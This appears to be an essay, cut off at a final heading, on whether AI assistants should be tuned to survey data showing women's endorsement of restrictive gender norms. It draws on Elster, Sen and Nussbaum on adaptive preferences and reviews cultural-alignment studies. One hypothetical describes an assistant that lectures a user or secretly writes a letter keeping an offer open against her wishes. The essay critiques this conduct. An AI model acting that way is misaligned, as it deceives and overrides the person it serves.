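# Adaptive preferences and whether women's endorsement of restrictive norms should guide AI values

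## The surveys, the AI systems and the argument for following the majority

A restrictive gender norm is a social rule that gives women less freedom than men, such as the rule that a wife needs her husband's permission to take a job. In surveys, large numbers of women agree with such norms, and in some countries most women do. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1980s over what this agreement means and how much weight a government or an aid agency should give it. Companies that build AI assistants now face the same question, because researchers have begun to compare AI models' answers with national opinion surveys, and some researchers adjust the models to match the surveys more closely.

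An endorsement is a person's stated agreement with a norm, for example in a survey. A woman who tells an interviewer that a husband may beat a wife who neglects the children has endorsed that norm, even if she privately disagrees with it or would act against it if the wife were her sister.

### What women answer

Much of the evidence comes from two survey programmes. One is the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which are household surveys in low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers ask women aged 15 to 49, and in many countries men as well, whether a husband is justified in hitting or beating his wife for each of five reasons: she burns the food, argues with him, goes out without telling him, neglects the children or refuses to have sex with him. Vartanova, Eriksson and Strimling (2026), in *Trends in the acceptability and prevalence of intimate partner violence*, analysed the answers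 of 1.9 million women in 69 countries. They counted a woman as accepting the violence unless she rejected all five reasons. They consider their totals conservative because the standard list omits infidelity, which other researchers have found to be the most widely accepted reason in many places.

Some national surveys use a longer list of reasons that might justify wife-beating, so their totals are only roughly comparable. Interviewers in Somalia and Somaliland gave six reasons in 2020. Most ever-married women accepted at least one, according to *Attitudes towards wife-beating justification and its association with female genital mutilation*, but only 41.6 per cent accepted the most common one, refusing sex. Kenyan interviewers gave eight reasons in 2022, and the East African newspaper Mwananchi reported that 51 per cent of rural women and 30 per cent of urban women accepted at least one.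 India's 2019–21 survey had seven. *The role of community-level men's and women's inequitable gender norms* lists the results for each reason, and the Indian fact-checking site BOOM reported the national totals. Disrespect to in-laws was the most widely accepted reason, with a third of men and a third of married women agreeing. Going out without telling the husband, the item closest to a plain rule about movement, was accepted by 20 per cent of married women and 16 per cent of men. Laos is at the low end, and *Correlates of attitudes toward wife beating among married/partnered individuals in Lao PDR* draws on a similar household survey from 2023 with the standard five reasons.

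The World Values Survey (WVS) is a series of national opinion surveys that researchers have run in waves since 1981, in more than 90 countries. Interviewers ask whether people agree with statements such as that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce, that university is more important for a boy than for a girl, and that men make better political leaders than women. The seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022, and an eighth began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey* page. *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023), a report by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), splits the answers by sex. For the jobs question, Pew Research Center (2010) published older figures for women and men from its own survey.

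| Statement | Country and year | Women who agree | Men who agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A husband is justified in beating his wife for at least one listed reason | Somalia and Somaliland, 2020 | 56.5% | no figure | *Attitudes towards wife-beating justification* |
| | India, 2019–21 | 45% | 44% | BOOM |
| | Kenya, 2022 | 43% | 35% | Mwananchi |
| | Laos, 2023 | 13.5% | 11% | *Correlates of attitudes toward wife beating* |
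| University is more important for a boy than for a girl | Pakistan, 2017–22 | 52% | 68% | UNDP |
| | Nigeria, 2017–22 | 34% | 50% | UNDP |
| | Egypt, 2017–22 | 25% | 36% | UNDP |
| | Germany, 2017–22 | 3% | 5% | UNDP |
| Men have more right to a job when jobs are scarce | Jordan, 2010 | 56% | 77% | Pew Research Center |

More recent figures on the jobs question combine men and women, but Egypt's still imply that most women agreed. In IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023), the International Household Survey Network's catalogue entry for Egypt, 67 per cent of the 1,200 respondents in 2018 agreed strongly that men should come first and another 22 per cent agreed. Women made up about half of the sample, so even if every man agreed, more than three-quarters of the women must have agreed too. The matching entry for the United States, IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024), puts agreement at under 5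 per cent in 2017. Pew Research Center's *Worldwide Optimism About Future of Gender Equality* (2020) gives medians of 40 per cent agreeing and 56 per cent disagreeing across 34 countries in 2019.

*Gender Attitudes and Trends*, from the regional survey project Arab Barometer, found that in eight of the twelve countries where it had results, more than half of women agreed that men are better political leaders. Women agreed less often than men in every one of these countries. Germany is again at the other end. UNDP combines the leaders question with one about equal rights and democracy, and 11 per cent of German women gave a biased answer to at least one, so at most 11 per cent can have agreed that men are better leaders.

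Vartanova and colleagues found that acceptance of wife-beating fell among women in 44 of the 47 countries with repeated surveys, by 1.3 percentage points a year on average. The fall is not always steady. In Zimbabwe, the share of women accepting it fell from 51 per cent in 1999 to 39 per cent in 2015, then was 40 per cent in 2023–24, according to The Herald's *Survey highlights need for rights education*. Akaliyski, Bowen and colleagues (2026) found in *Demographic processes constrain global growth in gender egalitarianism* that support for equality on the three WVS statements rose by about ten points on a 100-point scale in the average country between 1995 and 2022. It rose by less than three points for the average adult in the world, partly because populations grew faster in the less egalitarian countries.

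### How an AI assistant comes to have values

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program whose developers adjust billions of internal numbers until it predicts well how a piece of text continues. The text comes largely from the internet, much of it in English, and a model that predicts it well also reproduces the opinions common in it. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of five OpenAI models with national survey data, in which all five gave answers closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The developers then show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developers adjust the assistant towards answers that this model scores highly. The raters' sense of what is fair, polite or harmful therefore shapes the assistant, as do the company's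 instructions to them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) describes this work as often Western in its cultural perspective.

Developers also write rules of conduct. In one method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and the developers train it on the improved versions. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), researchers at Nokia Bell Labs consider including human rights among the principles. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Finally, a developer can tune a model for one region. The simpler way is to name the country in the model's instructions or write the instructions in that country's language. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) reports that this can shift the answers markedly towards that country's opinions. The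 more thorough way is fine-tuning, a further, shorter round of training on examples from the region. *LKValues* (2026) is a project to align models with the values of Sri Lankan society. The values or rules that developers train a system to follow are its alignment target. When the target is a particular population's answers, usually as recorded in surveys, researchers call this cultural alignment.

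Someone makes a choice at each of these stages, even if only about which text to collect or whom to hire as a rater. A developer who wants to know what people in Pakistan think about girls and universities can readily find the WVS figure, but has to decide what to do with it.

### Two errors

Suppose a young married woman in Lahore has a university place, her husband thinks a degree would be wasted on her, and she asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant replies that university matters more for men and that she should give up the place, because most women around her think so. This is deference, which means treating an endorsement as settling what should be done. Here the assistant defers to other women's endorsement, but it could also defer to her own. If she had once agreed that university matters more for men, it could hold her to that without asking whether she still agreed or what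 she wanted now.

In a second version of the case, she has thought about the university place, would rather stay at home while her children are small, and wants help with a polite letter turning it down. The assistant lectures her about patriarchy, or writes a letter that keeps the offer open without telling her. This is paternalism, which means overriding or discounting a person's own view for her supposed good. The same survey figure can lead a developer into either error, depending on whether he treats the 52 per cent as an instruction or as a symptom of adaptive preferences.

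### The argument for following the majority

The case for using the surveys as a guide to conduct has five premises.

1. An assistant for a society should reflect the values of the people there.
2. On norms that restrict women, women's own views should weigh most.
3. Surveys report those views accurately.
4. Women formed those views in a way that gives the views authority.
5. An assistant may apply a majority's view to every woman.

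Therefore, where most women endorse a restrictive norm, the assistant should follow the norm.

An AI assistant can describe a norm without following it. Any competent assistant should be able to tell a foreign visitor that many people in Egypt think men have the first claim on jobs. An assistant that follows the norm gives advice, ranks options and drafts letters as though that were true.

Under this argument, how an assistant should behave depends on where it is used. An assistant in Pakistan would have to treat university as more important for boys, while one in Nigeria, where a third of women agree, would not. An assistant in Somalia would have to follow the norm that accepts wife-beating. One in Kenya would not, unless the developer took rural Kenya as the relevant society, since a bare majority of women there accept the norm. A developer can act on the argument's premises without ever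 writing them down. Anyone who tunes a model to a country's survey answers and then releases it to everyone there has relied on the first, third and fifth.

The first premise appeals to people uneasy about a few companies, most of them American or Chinese, deciding what counts as a good life for the rest of the world. If nobody tunes the model, its values will most likely come from English-language text and the ratings of people the company happened to hire. The premise also has a practical appeal, because an assistant that knows nothing about local expectations gives bad advice about weddings, in-laws and employers, even if its principles are good.

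The second premise answers a complaint about the first, that "the values of the people there" include those of the men who gain from the restriction. Women live under these norms and know the consequences of obeying and breaking them. Combining men's and women's answers would also misstate what women think. In Nigeria, the combined figure on universities is 42 per cent, while the figure for women is 34 per cent. The premise does not always favour the freer answer, though. In Kenya it raises the share who accept wife-beating, because women there accept it more often than men do. A person who holds the premise out of respect for women, and not because she expects a particular result, will accept that.

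The third premise concerns accuracy. Large samples and standard questions are the best available way to hear from women who do not write newspaper columns or sit in parliament. Officials, clerics, activists and the developers' own impressions all leave out the farmer's wife with no schooling whom a DHS interviewer visits at home. But the premise would fail if women told interviewers something other than what they think. Our World in Data's *Share of women who believe a husband is justified in beating his wife* (2026), which republishes the DHS figures, cautions readers against automatically taking agreement as approval.

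The fourth premise is attractive because it is awkward to deny. Everybody's values come from somewhere, usually from parents, schools and neighbours, and we do not normally ask a Dutch woman to justify how she came to believe in equal pay before we take her belief seriously. Asking this only of poor women in conservative countries looks like contempt. Those who deny the premise usually point to adaptive preferences, which a person forms or alters because better options are out of reach. They then have to explain how an outsider could recognise such a preference.

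The fifth premise is the easiest to miss, but the argument needs it to reach any conclusion about a particular user. An assistant often knows little about the user, so it needs a default. If it must guess whether an unknown woman in Pakistan agrees with a norm that most Pakistani women endorse, "yes" is the better guess. Majorities also have authority, not just predictive value. People accept laws and school curricula that they voted against, because the other side had more votes and because some matters need one rule for everybody.

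## What happens when AI models are matched to survey answers on gender

A developer who accepts the first premise, that an assistant for a society should reflect the values of the people there, needs a way to measure how far a model is from those values. Researchers usually use the World Values Survey. They ask the model the survey's questions, compare its answers with the respondents', and adjust the model to close the gap.

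### Scoring a model against a survey

For each question, the researcher starts with the share of a country's respondents who chose each option. She then gives the model the question and options and tells it to pick one. The same model can answer differently on different attempts, so she repeats the question, often a hundred times or more, and counts how often it picks each option. She uses a formula to turn the difference between the people's shares and the model's into one number, then averages that number over all the questions.

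One common formula is the Wasserstein distance, which Santurkar and colleagues brought into this field in 2023 and which the researchers in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* also use. It measures how many answers would have to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn the people's shares into the model's:

W = ( |P₁ − M₁| + |P₂ − M₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Mₙ₋₁| ) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of options, P₁ is the share of people who chose the first option, P₂ is the share who chose the first or the second, and so on. The Ms are the corresponding shares for the model. The result runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 1, when all the people are at one end of the scale and the model is always at the other.

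Suppose that 40 per cent of the women in a country agree strongly that men have more right to scarce jobs, 30 per cent agree, 20 per cent disagree and 10 per cent disagree strongly. A model that always answers "disagree" is 0.4 away from them. A model that always answers "agree" is about 0.27 away, so it counts as better aligned. To reach 0, a model would have to give the four answers in the same proportions as the women, endorsing the norm in seven conversations out of ten regardless of who is asking.

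Some researchers doubt that these scores measure anything stable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* cites two 2025 studies. Khan and colleagues found that trivial changes in the format of a question could shift a model's answers by more than the differences between cultures. Shen and colleagues found that the values a model expresses in its answers correlate only weakly with its behaviour in situations where those values matter. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés?* (2026) rejects survey statistics altogether as a way of assessing cultural alignment.

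### Western answers and human rights

Even before a model is tuned to a country, its answers are closer to some countries' than to others'. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* examines whether models that are further from Western values also do worse on human rights. The researchers gave five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen) questions from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey without naming a country, so the answers show each model's defaults. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers there resembled the model's, then compared that ranking with how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic each country is. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3 leaned more towards Western countries than BLOOM and Qwen did.

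GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM then checked each answer against every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models marked it as one. The first row of the table is a correlation, where 0 means no lean towards Western countries. The other rows give the percentage of answers that violated at least one article.

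| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean towards Western countries | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Universal Declaration, articles on dignity and equality | 10.2 | 8.2 | 13.9 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Universal Declaration, all articles | 13.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| Asian (ASEAN) declaration | 16.7 | 13.5 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 13.7 |
| Arab charter | 13.0 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 12.3 | 15.4 |
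| African charter | 15.3 | 13.1 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 15.6 |

The researchers mainly found that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. Those figures fit a comparison with GPT-4, whose violation rate under the Universal Declaration is 2.1 percentage points below Qwen's and 3.7 below BLOOM's. The gaps are much smaller for GPT-3.5, which leaned furthest towards Western countries. Its rate is 0.1 points below Qwen's and 1.7 below BLOOM's, and under the Asian declaration it has the highest rate. Llama-3 has the highest rate on dignity and equality and under the Arab and African charters. GPT-4 has the lowest rate throughout, but five models ranked this way are weak evidence that being less Western itself causes the violations.

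The models' answers on gender are just as mixed. GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should know where his wife or girlfriend is all the time. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. GPT-3.5 and Qwen agreed that men, not women, should provide for the family, and GPT-3.5 also agreed that avoiding pregnancy is the woman's responsibility. Yet GPT-3.5 answered that a man is never justified in beating his wife, the answer given by 91 per cent of New Zealanders and 23 per cent of Tajikistanis.

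The method has weaknesses that bear on gender in particular. All three judges were also among the models being tested, so they graded their own answers. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and the judges matched the final verdict in 91 per cent of cases. But the two researchers had disagreed on 12 per cent, mostly over gender equality and discrimination, and the judges got about 85 per cent of those disputed cases wrong. Some answers counted as violations were also factual claims rather than endorsements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are fairly often kept from running for office, and the judges counted this as a breach of political rights. All five models are now several generations old, so the rates are weak evidence about today's assistants.

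The researchers found that the gender answers they flagged were most common among survey respondents in countries such as Kenya and Zimbabwe, and least common in countries such as New Zealand, Japan and Australia. This result does not depend on the judges' accuracy. A developer who tuned a model to match Zimbabwean answers on these questions would train it to give the flagged answers more often.

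Somewhat newer models still vary a great deal in how readily they endorse limits on rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* tested eleven models on 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, in English and seven other languages, and scored their responses from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it). Most models endorsed restrictions more in Hindi and Chinese than in English. GPT-3.5 scored 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The rights whose restriction models endorsed most readily included education and freedom of movement, which restrictive gender norms often limit. The scenarios are about people in general, so the scores don't measure how readily models endorse limits on women's rights in particular.

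The researchers also told the models to act as a defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, this choice moved the average score by 3.1 points out of a possible 4. Gemma 3, a Google model that mostly rejected restrictions by default, came close to endorsing all of them when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4. Telling a model which country its user comes from is a much milder instruction, but it works in the same way, and instructions can evidently change some models' answers a lot. Four people also judged 20 of the scenarios. No model differed significantly from them when it answered with a number, but nine of the eleven did when they wrote a paragraph, and most of those nine endorsed restrictions more readily than the people had. A good score on survey-style questions may therefore be a poor guide to the advice a user would get.

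### Training a model on a country's answers

According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, naming the country in the instructions improved the match for 71 to 81 per cent of countries in later GPT models, though the Western lean remained. Researchers also tested the method in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), putting 101 WVS questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions covering 13 countries.

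Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, used survey answers to fine-tune models. They started with 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, chosen to match the country's mix of sex, age and education, and kept only the questions about how people ought to live. For each person and each group of questions, a language model wrote realistic requests to an assistant, each with one reply that fitted the person's answers and one that did not. This produced about 500,000 examples. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1, a small open model, for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes the fitting reply more probable and the other one less so.

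The researchers tested the copies against different data, the GLOBE study, which scored 62 societies on nine cultural dimensions from the answers of about 17,300 middle managers. The models responded to 900 everyday dilemmas, and another model, GPT-5 Mini, placed each response on the GLOBE scales. Training cut the average distance from a country's scores by between 15.7 per cent (Japan) and 27.7 per cent (India). Naming the country in the instructions cut it by only 1.4 to 6.3 per cent, too little to rule out chance. The researchers also had 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan compare pairs of replies. Those who compared the trained model with the untrained one picked the trained one as more typical of their country about two-thirds of the time. The evaluators were mostly young and male, and they were asked what was typical of the country, not what they agreed with.

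On average, the models barely moved on GLOBE's dimension of gender egalitarianism, although they moved clearly on others, such as respect for hierarchy and planning for the future. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that current models' safety training resists the change, because matching some countries would mean endorsing unequal rights to work for men and women. The test may also be part of the reason, since the training data came from the general population and the target scores came from managers, whose views on women may differ. A model could therefore learn the views in its training data and still miss the target scores.

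The researchers then ask whether matching a country on this dimension would represent its culture faithfully or reproduce harmful bias, and they leave the question open. Their design narrows the question, because it trains models on what to recommend. They dropped survey questions about what the world is like, since such beliefs do not tell an assistant what to recommend. They also say that if a respondent thought men should have more right to jobs, their system wrote replies justifying that view. A model trained on those replies would argue for the view to an Indian woman who asked whether to apply for a job, rather than only report that many Indians hold it.

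Even when fine-tuning raises the score, it may do so by erasing disagreement. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small models on WVS answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan and Morocco. They told the models to answer as particular people, described by country, sex, age, class and education. All six came closer to the real answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. But human respondents used 3.6 different options per question on average, while the models used 2.1 to 2.7 before training and 1.1 to 1.7 after it. Most of the models had learned to give nearly everyone the same answer, usually a common one. For one Nigerian persona, training lowered a Qwen model's match from 51.5 to 37.6.

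The researchers tested only one kind of fine-tuning, on models far smaller than the leading assistants, so larger models may keep more variety. But Agarwal and colleagues found a similar loss with a different method, as their five country models kept only about 18 per cent of the real variation between the countries. On university education in Pakistan, a model that lost variety in this way would give the answer of the 52 per cent of women who think it is more important for boys, and omit the views of the other 48 per cent.

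### Women's answers inside the country average

The second premise gives most weight to women's own views, but a country average does not. A widely used question set by Durmus and colleagues (2023) includes the statement that men make better business executives than women. The set groups respondents only by country, as *SimBench* (2025) notes. A model that matches a country's overall answers can still be wrong about the women in it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with two equal-sized groups, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps these figures is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points but still matches the overall 50–50 split.

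Counting the two sexes equally, about two-thirds of Jordanians agree that men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. Among Jordanian women, 56 per cent agree. A model matched to the national figure would endorse the norm more often than women do, because it would be following men's views on a rule that benefits men.

Some researchers do separate women's answers from men's. In 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues grouped respondents by gender, education, class and age across 30 questions on mixed subjects. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses 63 profiles by country, sex, age and education, but tests them only on how important God is in the person's life. Fine-tuning a Polish model on the five profiles it had matched worst cut the mismatch by 16.8 per cent, and afterwards the worst-matched people were elderly Chinese instead of Americans.

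Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, come closest to a direct test. They gave four models 68 WVS questions, many of them on gender and sexual morality, and checked whether each answer was more common among women or men. All four models leaned slightly towards women's answers, but the lean was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-mini. The comparison pooled 51,130 women from all the surveyed countries, so it averaged women in Lahore with women in Berlin. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) looks at social characteristics besides nationality, and its questions include whether firms should be fined for paying men more than women for the same work, but it covers only Europe. None of these studies reports a score for Pakistani women on the gender questions alone.

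For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI replies to prompts about gender, then trained models on the ratings. Men rated the same replies as 18 per cent less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings wrote slightly less toxic replies than models trained on men's. Women agreed with one another no more than men did. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by about 50 per cent more than settling disagreements by majority vote before training. Few women in either country endorse restrictive norms, so the experiment cannot show what training on women's views would do in Egypt or Somalia.

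### What developers of regional models publish

Several groups build models for one language or region, such as Jais for Arabic and Nanda for Hindi. Agarwal and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that such models are often "fluent but foreign", meaning they handle the local language well but still reflect American values. Regional models may therefore not follow local gender norms by default.

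Published material for Arabic models shows developers trying to change this, and it mentions gender explicitly. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter that checks the replies of Arabic models for safety and cultural fit. The instructions for the model that grades the replies list values a reply should respect, including "gender roles", modesty, hospitality and regional customs, and treat support for views that conflict with core cultural or religious values as a failing. A separate harmlessness scale requires replies to be ethical, legal and safe, which would presumably rule out advice to beat a wife but would not obviously rule out advice to a wife to ask her husband's permission before taking a job.

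*Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) had native Arabic speakers from five regions rate models' replies to 1,623 prompts and justify each rating in writing. In the opening example, a reply that treated family as a purely relative idea scored 1.33 out of 5, while one based on the community's shared norms scored 5. The raters evidently wanted a reply written from inside their culture, which gives some support to the first premise. But a top score for shared norms about family doesn't settle how a model should reply to a woman who does not share them.

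The two methods also differ in who decides what the norms are. In the Arabic ratings, Arabic speakers decide, and a developer could count the women's ratings separately. The FanarGuard instructions don't define "gender roles", so the grading model has to interpret the phrase based on its training.

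## Adaptive preferences in Elster, Sen and Nussbaum

The fourth premise of the argument for following the majority is that women formed their views in a way that gives those views authority. This premise entitles a developer to tune a model to women's survey answers as given. The best-known challenge to it grew out of a dispute about utilitarianism, the doctrine that a society should aim for the greatest total welfare. Many economists measure welfare by how far people get what they want. The social theorist Jon Elster, the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum all objected that people often stop wanting what they cannot have. They differ over when this is a reason to set aside what a person says she wants.

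### The fox and the grapes

Elster builds the title chapter of *Sour Grapes* (1983) on the fable of a fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. If someone then kept the fox away from the grapes for good, a utilitarian would have to say that the fox loses nothing, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already convinced that he would never get any. Elster argues that this makes it hard to justify keeping the grapes from him by pointing to his own opinion of them.

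In what Elster calls adaptive preference formation, the available options shape a person's preference through a process the person does not control and usually does not notice. His definition concerns only this process, so the resulting preference need not be bad for the fox. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes how Elster separates this process from other ways a fox might come to leave grapes alone.

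Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from learning, character planning and precommitment. If the fox had once eaten the grapes and found them sour, he would have learned something. Elster expects such learning to last, whereas an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the options change, as with a person who prefers city life in the city and country life in the country. In character planning, the fox deliberately sets out to lose his taste for grapes, as a Stoic trains himself to want only what he has. In precommitment, he narrows his own options to suit a preference he already has, for example by asking the farmer to fence off the trellis because he is eating too many grapes.

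Elster also distinguishes adaptive preferences from wants that somebody else has deliberately planted, and from wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees the situation rather than what he wants. The fable of the fox and the grapes fits the last distinction badly, since a fox who decides that ripe grapes are green has changed his view of the grapes. Nussbaum doubts that anyone can separate wanting from seeing so cleanly.

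The Pakistani women who agree that university is more important for boys could have reached that view in any of these ways. One may have spent a year at university and disliked it. Another may have given up on the idea, without quite noticing, after her father said no. Both would give the interviewer the same answer, so we can't tell from a survey figure alone whose preferences are adaptive in Elster's sense.

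Elster offers a practical check: if a person is free to do something and free not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped her wish to do it. A woman who stays at home although her family would gladly pay for her degree passes. The check settles little about a woman whose family would refuse, because she might have wanted to stay at home anyway. It may also pass too many people, since a free choice in adulthood can still reflect expectations learned in childhood.

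### Sen's argument against satisfaction as the test

A girl who has never thought of university has no such desire to give up, so Elster's fox is a poor model for her. Sen's argument in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987) covers her as well. It starts from the claim that people who live with deprivation for a long time scale down what they want. They may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change or resigned to their fate, and they may accept the established order as legitimate. Sen does not treat this as foolish, because limiting one's desires to what seems feasible saves a person from constant disappointment.

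Sen argues that measures of happiness or satisfied desire then register little loss, because people who have learned to want little are easy to satisfy. But a woman who is underfed or overworked is deprived whatever she reports. He concludes that satisfaction cannot be the test of how well off people are, and so cannot be the test of whether a society treats them justly. He is arguing against welfarism, the view that the goodness of a situation depends only on people's utility, meaning their happiness or the fulfilment of their desires. Utilitarianism is one form of welfarism.

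A welfarist could accept that people scale down their wants and that the measures miss this, but still deny that anything is wrong. Sen therefore needs a standard of deprivation that does not depend on how the deprived person feels. He uses what people are able to do and be, such as avoiding early death or being well nourished, some of which can be counted. In the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, while Africa had 102. Sen calculated that about 30 million more women would have been alive in India if it had had Africa's ratio. A satisfaction survey could not measure that loss, because it can include only women who survived.

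Sen's best-known example is a 1944 health survey of an area near Calcutta, conducted by researchers from the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health a year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum reports that 45.6 per cent of widowers ranked their own health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows in India tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition. Sen argues that the widows had quietly accepted their condition, and that utilitarian measures treat their distorted self-assessments as authoritative.

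The gap may have more than one cause. A widow may have known she was ill but thought it improper or pointless to tell an official. Nussbaum adds that the widowers' answers may be distorted too, because men who are used to having a wife look after them may feel unusually discontented once she is gone. The pattern also did not hold in India's 2004 national survey, in which older widows reported about 13 per cent more illness than older widowers. The 1944 figures are good evidence that reported health can differ from real health, but weaker evidence about what the widows thought.

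Sen still considers women's own views important, partly because they affect how women fare. In his model of the household, husband and wife both gain from cooperating but have opposed interests in dividing the gains, and a wife who attaches less value to her own well-being tends to get a worse share. Inequalities often last, he writes, by "making allies out of the deprived". He also separates a person's well-being from her agency, which covers all the goals she pursues, including her duties to others. A woman who puts her family first may be pursuing a goal that deserves weight, but that doesn't show she is doing well.

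If Sen's argument is right, surveys in which women agree with a norm do not show that the norm does them no harm. The argument does not establish that any particular woman agreed because she was deprived.

### Vasanti, Jayamma and the list

Nussbaum accepts Sen's argument but thinks it leaves implicit which losses matter, so she gives an account of them. She draws on the lives of women she met in India, including Vasanti, who stayed for years with an abusive husband. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot. She eventually left her husband, and she now helps other battered women report their cases and presses the police to act on them.

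Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his wages on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest, because she thought this was how things were and would remain. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, Nussbaum also met severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme reached them, they did not consider themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded that the local government provide clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

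Nussbaum distinguishes knowing that your situation is bad from knowing that you have a right to a better one. Vasanti had always known that her situation was bad, but not that her husband was violating her rights. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh had to learn both. The difference matters for the DHS question on wife-beating, which asks whether a husband is *justified*. A woman in Vasanti's earlier position, who hated the beatings but knew of no rule against them, might well have answered yes.

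One objection to Elster's definition is that everybody adapts to something, often for the better. Children give up wanting to fly like birds, Nussbaum gave up wanting to be the best opera singer in the world, and a short man may give up on professional basketball. These changes fit the definition, since the people adjust to their circumstances without planning to and are not free to do otherwise. But nobody has wronged them, and some philosophers defend many such preferences as fully rational. Elster has other cases in mind, such as people under feudalism who did not aspire to political equality. Nussbaum argues that Elster needs a theory of what people have a right to in order to distinguish the serf from the would-be opera singer, and he does not give one.

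Her own theory is a list of central capabilities. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, an idea that Sen introduced in his Tanner Lectures of 1979, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach*. Nussbaum's list has ten entries:

- a life of normal length
- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from violence and freedom to move about
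- the use of the senses, imagination and thought, which includes education
- emotional attachment
- practical reason, or the ability to form and follow one's own plan of life
- affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal
- a relationship with animals and nature
- play
- control over one's surroundings, through political participation and through property and work on equal terms with others

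Norms that accept wife-beating, favour boys for university or give men the first claim on jobs each conflict with at least one item on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Nussbaum holds that when a society chooses its basic political principles, it should disregard a habitual preference to go without something on the list, but count an equally habitual preference to have it.

So the origin of a preference does not decide whether it counts. A defender of the fourth premise can point out that a Dutch woman's belief in equal pay also came from her upbringing, and Nussbaum can agree. She would still set aside a Pakistani woman's agreement that university is for boys, because education is on her list of central capabilities. This is more defensible than claiming to know how millions of women formed their opinions, but it makes the argument depend entirely on the list.

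### An opportunity a woman may decline

For each item on her list, Nussbaum's political goal is capability, which means being able to do or be something, rather than functioning, which means actually doing or being it. Someone who fasts and someone who starves both go without food, but only the first could have eaten. A government that follows Nussbaum makes sure that women can study, vote and take jobs, and then lets them decide whether to do so. Public Discourse, reviewing her later work, quotes her as finding a "huge moral difference" between promoting health and promoting health capabilities, because only promoting capabilities respects a person's choice of how to live.

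Wearing a veil or staying at home is therefore compatible with the list, but a rule that forces other women to do so is not. Nussbaum's example is Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman who regretted giving up the veil and in some respects wished to return to it. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling for all Pakistani women, she vehemently refused, because she thought that men should restrain themselves and that other women should keep their choice. Many survey questions don't separate a woman's preference for herself from her support for a rule. A woman who agrees that men should have more right to scarce jobs is supporting a rule for all women, even if she is thinking only of her own wish not to work.

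The distinction also separates the two women in Lahore. The one who has thought about her university place and wants a letter turning it down is declining to use a capability, and Nussbaum gives nobody a reason to stop her. But the university's offer may not be enough to give her that capability, because Nussbaum counts the options a person actually has as well as her inner abilities. If the young woman's husband would throw her out for accepting, she has little opportunity to take up the place.

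### Who writes the list

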